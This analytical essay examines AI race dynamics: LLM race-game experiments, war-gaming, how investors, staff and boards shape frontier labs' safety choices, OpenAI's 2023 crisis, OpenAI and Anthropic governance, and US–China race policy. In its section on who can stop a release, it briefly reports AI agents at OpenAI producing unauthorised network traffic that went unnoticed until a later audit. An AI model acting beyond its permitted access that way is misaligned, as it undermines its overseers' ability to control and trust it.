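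It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time.

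A model that often chooses Safe in this game is therefore not necessarily safe, and its behaviour does not predict what the head of an AI company would do. The results are more useful as a warning to researchers who simulate races with language models in place of people. Their findings may depend mostly on which model they choose and how they word the instructions.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano between 84 and 87 per cent. The payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players, so these races do not properly test the theory that competitors take more risks when there are more of them.

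### Role-playing the race

The experiments above reduce the race to one repeated choice. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise developed by researchers in Cambridge and Oxford, gives players many more options. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four or more teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu. In each turn, a team divides its research effort between branches of AI and takes up to two other actions it invents. For example, a company might hire away a rival's researchers, or a government might nationalise a company. Teams commit to their moves without knowing the others', and they can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, including how safe an advanced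 AI turns out to be.

Several patterns kept recurring:

- Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally.
- American companies sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China.
- Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so there was no single winner.
- When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI.
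- Teams stole one another's models and research secrets in most games.
- Cooperation usually came about only when governments imposed it, and teams often cheated on agreements to slow down.

Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate. The experience also left the facilitators more worried that a race could lead to war.

These patterns fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the study. They worked mainly from memory, with written records of only 17 of the 43 games, and they do not report how often each pattern occurred. One purpose of the game is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so its rules already include ways for everyone to lose.

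The players were not typical decision-makers either. In at least 25 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI risk. People who already believe that races are dangerous may act out the race they expect. But four games were for groups from AI companies, who know the pressures first-hand.

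The exercise is more useful for finding moves that simpler models leave out. Players in Intelligence Rising stole rivals' models and cut off their chip supplies, neither of which is possible in a two-player game with only Safe and Unsafe choices. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made relations between the teams less stable.

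## How do investors, directors, staff and customers shape a company's safety decisions?

In the models and most of the experiments above, each competitor is a single player with one set of aims. In a real company, many people with different aims affect whether a system gets another month of testing. They often do so through an influence chain, in which each party puts pressure on the next. A party can reward or penalise the next only if it has something the next one wants, such as money, labour or business, and can see some of what the next one does. It tends to reward what it can see.

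### Who can influence a company, and how

Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, list nine kinds of party that can affect how a company develops AI. Managers, workers and investors are inside the company. Outside it are business partners and competitors (which count as one kind), industry consortia, nonprofit organisations, the public, the media and governments. The parties closest to a company's daily decisions have these levers:

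| Party | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set goals, review procedures, pay and release dates | They need money and staff, and directors can dismiss the chief executive |
| Staff | Shape the design, object, leak, sign letters, walk out or resign | Managers can dismiss them, especially if others could do their jobs |
| Investors | Question managers, vote on resolutions, replace directors, sue or sell their shares | Most resolutions are not binding, and founders may hold most of the votes |
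| Suppliers and customers | Set terms, or refuse to supply or buy | The largest AI companies can often dictate terms to them |
| Competitors | Win customers away, or set an example | They cannot give orders |

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who appoint the chief executive, so in principle investors have final authority. In practice they rarely replace a board. Activist investors ran 205 campaigns in 2019 and won only 76 board seats, according to a count that Cihon and colleagues cite. Skilled AI researchers can have more influence than most shareholders because they are hard to replace.

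### How a rival's release can shorten a safety test

The following chain is an illustration, with an invented company and invented figures.

1. A rival releases a model that scores higher on public tests. Outsiders do not know how carefully the rival checked it for dangers, so they compare only performance.
2. Some large customers switch to the rival. They have checked that its model is accurate and keeps their data private. They ignore the risk of a catastrophe, which would hurt them whichever company they bought from.
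3. The company's finance team lowers its revenue forecast for next year from $20 billion to $18 billion. The forecast has a line for lost customers but none for the dangers of the next model.
4. Investors who are about to put in new money value the company at 20 times its forecast revenue, so the valuation falls from $400 billion to $360 billion. They offer the old price if the next model comes out by the middle of June. The danger they consider is a lawsuit or scandal that would make their shares worth less.
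5. The board needs the money and accepts. It had expected a release in late July, and its list of risks now includes "delay".
6. The chief executive gives the evaluators the new date. Training ends on 1 May, so they have six weeks instead of twelve. They drop the slowest tests, which look for rare behaviour during long tasks.

Each party in this chain responded to something it could measure: a test score, a contract, a forecast, a share price or a date. The parties stopped considering the risk of a catastrophe at the second step, and by the end that risk had grown because tests were skipped.

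Information can also get lost as it passes from staff back up to investors. The evaluators might report that they found no serious problem in the tests they had time for. The chief executive then tells the board that they found no serious problem, and the investors hear that the model is safe.

Any one of these parties could stop this pressure from weakening safety. The board could refuse the investors' terms, for example, or customers could ask to see safety test results. But a board that refused would lose the investment, while most of the benefit of the lower risk would go to people outside the company.

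### Why four overseers may be no better than one

Directors, investors, outside evaluators and large customers could each object to a dangerous release, but how much protection they provide together depends on whether they judge independently.

Suppose four parties review every release, and each would stop a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that all four miss the danger is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 per cent, so together they stop 59 per cent of dangerous releases. If the other three always follow the first, they stop only 20 per cent.

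Overseers can follow one another without meaning to. They may all rely on the same test report from the company, or an investor may assume that the directors have already looked into the matter. If two of the four judge independently and the other two follow one of them, the four together stop 36 per cent.

Independent overseers also sometimes stop safe releases. If four overseers each independently stopped 5 per cent of safe releases, together they would stop 19 per cent. A company in a close race therefore has a reason to prefer overseers who can only advise. Those overseers contribute to the 59 per cent only if somebody with the authority to stop a release listens to them.

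### The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its business into a subsidiary that could sell investors a capped share of its profits. The nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, kept control. Their duty was to the mission of building safe AGI that benefits all of humanity. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49 per cent of the subsidiary.

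Fried and Reiter (2026) reconstruct OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis, largely from press reports, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only moments beforehand. It had no vote on the board, but it and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. When a senior manager told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

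On 19 November the board appointed an outsider as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, who had chaired OpenAI's board, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move there unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, signed it as well. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman came back, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left.

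Many OpenAI employees owned shares and had few opportunities to sell them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites reports that outside investors were withdrawing from a purchase of staff shares and considering valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. After Altman returned, a sale to Thrive went ahead in February 2024. It valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

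The decision by OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss Altman put the value of the staff's shares at risk, which led staff to threaten to leave and so put pressure on the board. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible. If they had gone, much of the same research would presumably have continued at Microsoft, where the board had no authority to stop it.

The motives of the directors and staff are still disputed. According to press reports, directors worried that Altman was selling products too fast and telling them too little. He had also reportedly clashed with one of them, Helen Toner, over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Toner later said the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may simply have disliked Altman. *Amoral Drift* describes its account of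 the staff's financial motive as speculation. Staff may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at a sudden and poorly explained decision. The crisis is therefore much better evidence of who could overrule whom at OpenAI than of a conflict between safety and profit.

### Are independent directors too weak or too powerful?

*Amoral Drift* takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used the term for public companies' tendency to abandon their social aims under market pressure. In their account, the pressure comes from shareholders. Someone with a few shares knows that their decision will hardly affect a takeover, so they sell to the highest bidder even if they dislike the bidder's plans. Managers then put profit first to keep such bidders away. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to prevent this by protecting their directors from shareholders.

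*Amoral Drift* argues that this protected against the wrong people, and that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a stake in the company's future profits and also provide something it cannot do without. If dissatisfied, they can take away the company's researchers or computers, whereas an ordinary shareholder can sell their shares. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

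Owning shares can also make employees more willing to take risks. Suppose a rushed release is equally likely to triple a company's value or ruin it. An employee who gets only a salary could lose their job and would gain little. An employee with $2 million in shares would end up with either $6 million or nothing, an average of $3 million.

Young companies pay staff in shares because they lack cash, so the problem is hard to avoid. *Amoral Drift* considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But whoever measured safety would have a large influence on pay, and some harms might appear only long after the usual three-year period for such awards. The chapter also considers issuing bonds that become costly for the company if it abandons its mission, but suggests that too few investors would probably buy them.

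Fried and Reiter, by contrast, worry that directors who can override investors may do too much. Nobody can dismiss such directors, and nothing rewards them for achieving their mission. An earlier example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave that company a permanent right to sell it there, so the directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

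Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board did much the same. Altman stayed, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Sutskever, eventually left to start competing companies. If the models that link more competitors to more danger are right, their departures may have increased the risk both inside and outside OpenAI.

The evidence comes from only two cases, and one involves an ice cream company rather than an AI developer. The researchers who left OpenAI may have had other reasons. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. He and Reiter say they do not know whether society is better off with such directors at OpenAI.

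The two worries are compatible, since OpenAI's board had enough power to start a crisis but not enough to prevail. Fried and Reiter doubt that ordinary directors, who answer to investors, would have caused either crisis. But such directors also have less reason to consider a danger that falls mostly on people outside the company.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic are governed now

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to remove the cap on profits and leave the nonprofit with a large stake but no control. One apparent reason was that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on ending the cap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, insisted that it keep control. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company. Microsoft owns 27 per cent, and other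 investors and staff own 47 per cent.

Anthropic's equivalent of the Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. There were three of them in January 2026, although the Trust has room for five. The two arrangements differ in how much power they leave to investors:

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
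|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's profits | 26% | None |
| Directors it appoints | All | Four of seven |
| Can it halt a release itself? | Yes, through its safety committee | No |
| Can investors remove its powers? | No | Yes, with a large enough majority |

OpenAI's rules are strict on paper. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

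Fried and Reiter nevertheless doubt that OpenAI's directors will restrain the company soon. Rivals have caught up, so a halt at OpenAI alone would protect the public less, and engineers could take a halted project to another company or start their own. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the Foundation has more money for its causes if the company does well. The first two reasons come directly from competition, which makes the directors' legal power less useful when other developers are close behind.

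The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board gives it less power than it appears to. Some decisions require either the votes of five of the seven directors or the consent of a director whom certain investors elect. Anthropic has not published the agreement that lists these decisions.

A large majority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". The required majority grows over time, but Anthropic has not disclosed its size. Fried and Reiter expect this power to discourage the trustees from acting unreasonably, but think investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity were really in danger.

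That assumes investors would recognise the danger. If the trustees' appointees delayed a profitable model because of a risk that investors considered remote, investors would find the delay unreasonable, even though it might be exactly the sort of decision Anthropic created the Trust for. Legal enforcement of the Trust's duties is similarly one-sided. The company and its larger stockholders can sue the trustees. As *Amoral Drift* points out, stockholders might sue trustees for harming the company but would hardly sue them for allowing something unsafe and profitable.

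### Computing contracts, lenders and the stock market

Long contracts for computing power make it more expensive to slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years.

Suppose a company earns $5 billion a month and has promised to pay $4 billion a month for computers. If a delayed release reduces its revenue by 10 per cent, its monthly surplus falls by half, from $1 billion to $500 million. If the company could also cut its computing costs by 10 per cent, the surplus would fall by only 10 per cent.

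An AI company could slow down by using its computers to serve customers or do safety research instead of training a more powerful model, though it would still need enough revenue to pay for the computers. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the companies' funding will prevent them from slowing down.

Lenders have less reason than shareholders to favour a gamble, because they get back at most the loan and the interest, however successful the company becomes. This could make lenders a cautious influence, but a company can go bankrupt and fail to repay them because it released a product too late as well as because the product caused an accident. According to Cihon and colleagues, lenders who buy a company's bonds also have little influence over it, since the company can easily borrow from others.

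A stock market listing would add many new owners. By October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, while OpenAI had ruled out a listing that year, according to press reports that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Anthropic's seven founders each owned slightly less than 2 per cent of the company in February 2026, so together they could block a change to the Trust only if the change required a majority of more than about 86 per cent. A listing would probably reduce their share further. But a large majority may be harder to assemble from thousands of small shareholders, some of whom never vote.

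Listed companies in the United States must also tell investors about the main risks to their business. But in 2021, Cihon and colleagues found that AI took up only a small part of what Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft disclosed. These disclosures cover risks to investors, so they may include little about harm to anyone else.

### When pressure makes a company more careful

Staff, investors and competitors have also pushed companies towards caution. In 2018 an anonymous source, probably a Google employee, revealed that the company was helping the US Department of Defense classify drone videos in a programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and Google announced that it would leave the project. After a similar leak and a letter with more than 1,000 signatures later that year, Google decided to drop a censored search engine for China.

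Managers sometimes invite such pressure. Axon, which sells police equipment, set up an ethics board and followed its advice not to sell facial recognition to police departments.

At Amazon, protest took longer to have any visible effect. In 2018 hundreds of employees asked it to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and it refused. Shareholders proposed resolutions on the subject in 2019 and 2020. The US financial regulator stopped Amazon from blocking a vote, but the resolutions failed. Later in 2020, after a police officer killed George Floyd and protests spread across the country, IBM stopped selling the technology to the police. Amazon and Microsoft soon did the same.

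Microsoft's president mentioned the other two companies' decisions when he explained his own, so restraint may have spread from one competitor to the next. But all three faced the same protests, so each might have stopped without the others' example. The sequence also suggests that a tactic that fails on its own may work when several groups apply pressure at once.

None of these companies had to delay its most important product. Google lost one military project and an unlaunched search engine, but a frontier developer that held back its best model would risk much more. Staff letters also often fail. About 6,000 Amazon employees unsuccessfully asked the company to stop using AI for oil extraction, and Microsoft went ahead with a bid for a military computing contract despite an open letter from its staff.

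Staff can push a company to go faster or slower because it needs them. The shortage of skilled researchers that helped Google's employees also helped OpenAI's employees defeat their board. Cautious employees can resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". A resignation may attract attention, but it also leaves the company with one fewer cautious employee.

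### Who has the authority to stop?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that many people around a frontier developer can warn it, but hardly anyone can stop it. They define control as the power of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt it in time to make a difference. Under this definition, those people must also be accountable if they fail to act.

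In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, and compared the plan to bank supervision. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out three ways bank supervision differs. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. As a last resort, it can also intervene directly, for example by freezing a product or making the bank raise more capital. An evaluator without these powers is closer to an auditor.

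One proposal is to place a team of supervisors inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund. The team could stop a few specified actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or releasing a model above a set level of capability. Until such a team exists, a company could at least publish who made each important decision and whether anyone challenged it. It could also publish how long each system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A company that starts on a new system before the last one has been fully checked may carry unsolved problems forward. In May 2026, for example, engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents, but they understood its significance only after an audit in July.

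OpenAI has a partial answer to the question in the paper's title, because the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. But the committee belongs to the organisation that controls the company, so it is not an outside check. By the paper's standard, a power is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company, but they can only replace the directors they appointed, with no guarantee that the new ones will act differently.

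The distinction between advice and authority is useful, but there is little evidence that the proposed measures would work. Rosenbacke and colleagues list 50 older safeguards, from referees to product recalls, and find that almost all began as a single rule. They chose the list to illustrate their argument, and it leaves out single rules that failed. One of their examples also shows that people with authority may not use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but did not use its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

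Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that customers will reward companies that can say who checked a system and who could have stopped it. A hospital has to justify its decisions to patients, and a bank to its regulator, so both might prefer such a supplier. But if customers, insurers and owners do not ask for this information, the first company to accept supervision bears the cost and gains nothing. A company facing an expensive halt could also withdraw from the supervision agreement or move the work abroad. They therefore suggest that the power to stop training and releases should take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed up.

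## How do companies and governments push each other to go faster?

A supervisor with the power to halt a training run would probably need a government's support. But American technology companies have told their government for years that strict rules would help China, and many officials now make the same argument.

Companies and governments can give each other reasons to hurry. Companies point to a foreign rival when they ask for electricity, chips and lighter rules. Officials who accept the argument relax the rules, speed up data centre construction and buy AI for the armed forces. The rival state may see this as a threat and respond, and the companies can then cite its response in their next request.

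### What companies ask for in China's name

In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans began to worry about losing a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces how technology companies have used that worry since then. Some of its examples are:

| Who | When | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
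| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2017 | China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars of public money |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | 2018 | Restrictions would make America fall behind Chinese competitors | Freedom to develop products such as facial recognition |
| A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | A Californian bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests before release |
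| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | 2025 | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan for winning it |
| OpenAI | 2025 | American AI had to prevail over China's "autocratic, authoritarian AI" | Data centres, government orders and freer use of copyrighted training data |

The last row comes from OpenAI's advice to the White House on a national plan for AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in that advice and used it to support every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that Google gave similar advice, describing a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

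Some of these people surely believe what they say, but an American official who dealt with Altman's 2017 claim later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Companies also cite the threat from China to support opposite requests. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, because he fears that China could overtake the United States if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from such chips, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use Nvidia's chips, though both companies may still be sincere. The goal of beating China therefore gives policymakers little guidance until someone explains what winning would mean.

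Companies and their investors also spend money on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs and funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China.

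It is hard to tell how much this lobbying has affected American policy. Many officials already agreed with the industry when they took office. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main AI appointees, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Trump also revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, two months before OpenAI and Google sent their advice. The companies may therefore have influenced policy more through the people who moved into government than through the advice they sent.

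### How the race became government policy

Both recent American administrations have wanted to beat China in AI, but in different ways. Joe Biden's administration mainly tried to slow China down. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Some of his senior officials came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that, for these officials, every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

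Donald Trump's administration used the race with China as an argument against regulation. On the day that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, DeepSeek released R1, a model that many Americans took as a sign that China was catching up. David Sacks, then the White House's head of AI policy, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies" without regard for whether China would do the same. R1 came out too late to have caused the decision, so Sacks was using it to defend a policy the administration had already chosen.

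At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In May, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said the US would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law.

In July 2025 the administration published its national plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with the title "Winning the Race". In the foreword, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. Asia Times counted more than 90 federal policy actions in the plan. They fall under three headings, which the White House summarises as follows:

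- **Innovation:** remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and get government departments to use more AI, above all the Department of Defense.
- **Infrastructure:** speed up permits for chip factories and power plants, and build secure data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The stated reason is that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China's grid has grown quickly.
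- **Diplomacy:** export American AI to allies, and enforce the controls on chips more strictly.

Alongside measures to speed up AI development, the plan includes research on how to understand and control AI systems, better testing methods, and government checks of frontier models for national security risks. A state that wants to win still has reasons to want reliable AI that enemies cannot misuse. But the government can pay for such research without slowing anyone down, whereas a rule that delays a release conflicts directly with the plan's main aim.

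The language was much the same in 2026. When US Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on regulation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that the real danger was letting another country set the global standard. In August, Zuckerberg recommended "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A month later, while Amodei's call for pacing was getting wide news coverage, Trump insisted in a statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues that "[w]e are leading China, and all others".

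American officials disagree about what winning the AI race would mean. Krishnan has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. This is a contest for customers rather than a race in the narrow sense, because the second-best supplier can still do well. Yet officials use it to justify the same light regulation as a race to AGI would.

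### Would lighter rules produce a lead?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. This belief is true only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down noticeably, and the speed gained by dropping them makes the country safer than the rules would have. He thinks all three claims are false.

Abiri points out that the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that fast, a country permanently gives up its rules for an advantage that soon disappears. However, his article dates from August 2025, and Chinese models were still roughly half a year behind in 2026. The American lead is short but has lasted, and nobody has shown that stricter rules would have made it shorter.

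Abiri supports the second claim largely with research on environmental regulation. A review of that research found that environmental rules generally had little effect on whether companies could compete, and sometimes led them to invent cleaner technology. Clear rules can also reassure investors. But a frontier developer that must wait two months for a safety test may well lose its lead, whereas a factory does not usually lose its market while it installs a filter, so such a rule probably harms the developer more. If the rule also applied to its American competitors, only foreign developers could take advantage of the delay, and they start from further behind.

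Lawfare makes a more modest objection that doesn't depend on any of Abiri's three answers. It argues that American superiority in AI has some value, but that the government should still compare the costs and benefits of each rule, as it does with every other technology.

### The state as a customer

Governments also influence developers by buying from them. The US Department of Defense requested about $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. During this period Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that adopted new technology fastest would win wars. Scale AI won a $249 million contract with the department in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive also warned of Chinese dominance, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

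The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the supposed arms race as good for American AI companies because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps from others. When a company sells a government AI as a weapon against China, that government cares less about price than most customers do, and it will want a better version as soon as it thinks China has one.

Military customers also put pressure on developers to loosen the limits they set. Suppose a defence ministry offers $500 million a year for a model that can choose targets without human approval. One developer's terms forbid this use, so the ministry buys from a competitor whose terms allow it. The first developer loses $500 million a year, which its competitor can spend on research, and the ministry still uses AI in the way the first developer wanted to prevent. Refusing would have prevented this use only if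 every capable supplier had also refused.

In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US Defense Department drone programme, but the department's budget for AI more than doubled a few years later.

A government has more power over developers than other large customers do, because it also sets safety rules and decides on export licences and permits for power plants. A developer that depends on these decisions risks losing more than a contract if it refuses a government's request. In principle, a government could use the same power to encourage caution, for instance by buying only models that have passed an independent safety test. Armed forces have some reason to do so, since an unreliable weapon can kill their own soldiers.

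### The security dilemma

When one state arms or invests to protect itself, a rival often cannot tell whether it is preparing to defend or to attack. The rival therefore prepares as well, and both may end up less secure although neither wanted a conflict. This problem, called a security dilemma, is worse when the same equipment, such as a tank, can be used for both defense and attack. AI is an extreme case because military and civilian systems are so hard to tell apart.

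Export controls on chips show how such a cycle can work. Supporters in Washington saw the 2022 controls as protection against a dangerous rival, while Beijing could see them as an attempt to keep China weak. At the end of July 2025, China's government summoned Nvidia to explain a suspected hidden capability in its chips. Nvidia denied that it existed. UTS (2025) interpreted the summons as a signal that China would push harder to make everything itself, "from software to silicon". On 30 April 2026, shortly before a meeting between the two countries' leaders, American regulators tightened their rules for electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Beijing protested sharply (Zhang, 2026).

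Whether the controls have slowed China is disputed. According to Phenomenal World (2025), it is at least as likely that they spurred Chinese innovation, since developers with few chips had to use them more efficiently. But American companies have far more computing power and still release the most capable models, as one would expect if the controls worked. A shortage of chips may hold Chinese developers back for some years while also giving their government a strong reason to build an industry that the United States cannot cut off.

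The American government has loosened its controls on chip exports several times, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A country determined to win a race to AGI would presumably keep its best chips from its rival, and Rendall and colleagues take the looser controls as a sign that even the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Commercial pressure can explain the change, since Nvidia and several of its customers lobbied against stricter controls. Their influence worked against one kind of race policy, but not in favour of caution.

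### Is China racing to AGI?

China's main policy documents suggest that its government cares more about using AI than about being first to AGI. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to bring AI into many industries to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only cautiously, saying that China will "explore development paths" for it. In the party newspaper *People's Daily*, the country's top economic planners compared AI to the steam engine, the internet and electricity, which gave no decisive victory to whoever had it first.

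Several specialists Transformer interviewed see the same priority. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, points out that this approach suits a country with strong industry but few advanced chips. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, believes an AI must first be able to act in the physical world.

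There is also evidence that points towards a race:

- The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI.
- *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 study, cites an announcement by the Bank of China of 1 trillion yuan of investment.
- The same study cites a Reuters report that China told its leading AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States, for security reasons.
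- By late 2025 some American observers had noticed more Chinese discussion of superintelligence.

None of this is conclusive. A state can invest heavily in AI and protect its experts without wanting AGI first.

The argument that China is not racing also has weak points. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI. But Zhipu is one of the smaller Chinese developers, and Alibaba alone has announced more than $53 billion in investment. America's much larger share of the world's new computing power is better evidence that China is not racing. Transformer also argues that a serious state project would require China to bring its computing power under central control, and that it has made no concerted effort to do so. But the United States hasn't done that either, and its companies are racing. If Chinese companies were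 racing each other in the same way, their government's plans would show little of it.

Much of the published doubt also goes back to one researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. He helped write the study behind Transformer's article. Rendall and colleagues draw on his work, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also draws on it, quoting his view that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. The agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Still, the Chinese documents are public, and specialists from several institutions interpret them similarly.

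On this evidence, the Chinese government's main goal is probably to spread AI through the economy, while some Chinese companies aim at AGI with less money and fewer chips than their American competitors. That could change quickly if the Chinese government came to believe that AGI was near and that the US government meant to use it for domination.

### What happens when one side misreads the other

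A government can start a race by mistake even when it judges the evidence sensibly. In the assurance game described earlier, a country does better to hold back only if it thinks the other is more than about 64 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose the United States is 80 per cent sure that China is holding back, and then learns that China is building a group of huge data centres. A country in a race would certainly build them, but there might also be, say, a 40 per cent chance that a country would build them if it only wanted AI for its factories and hospitals.

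Of 100 hypothetical rivals like this one, 20 are racing and 80 are holding back. All 20 that are racing build the data centres, and so do 32 of those holding back. If China builds them, the United States should therefore still think that China is probably holding back, with a chance of 32 in 52, or about 62 per cent. But the United States needs that chance to be at least 64 per cent to hold back itself, so it races, which gives China a strong reason to race too.

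The figures are invented, but they show why it matters which signs a government looks at. Data centres are poor evidence that a country is racing to build AGI, because countries that aren't racing want them too. A secret state project that took over the best researchers and chips would be much better evidence, because a country interested only in its factories would have little need for one.

A government could also make the opposite mistake and wrongly believe that its rival was holding back. It might then discover a secret project only when it was too late to catch up. People who favour racing fear this mistake most, and they can reasonably reply that a government could easily publish a plan about factories and hospitals while racing in secret. How cautious a country should be about each mistake depends on how bad the consequences would be. The worse it would be to lose to a racing rival,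 the more certain the country needs to be that its rival is holding back before it does the same.

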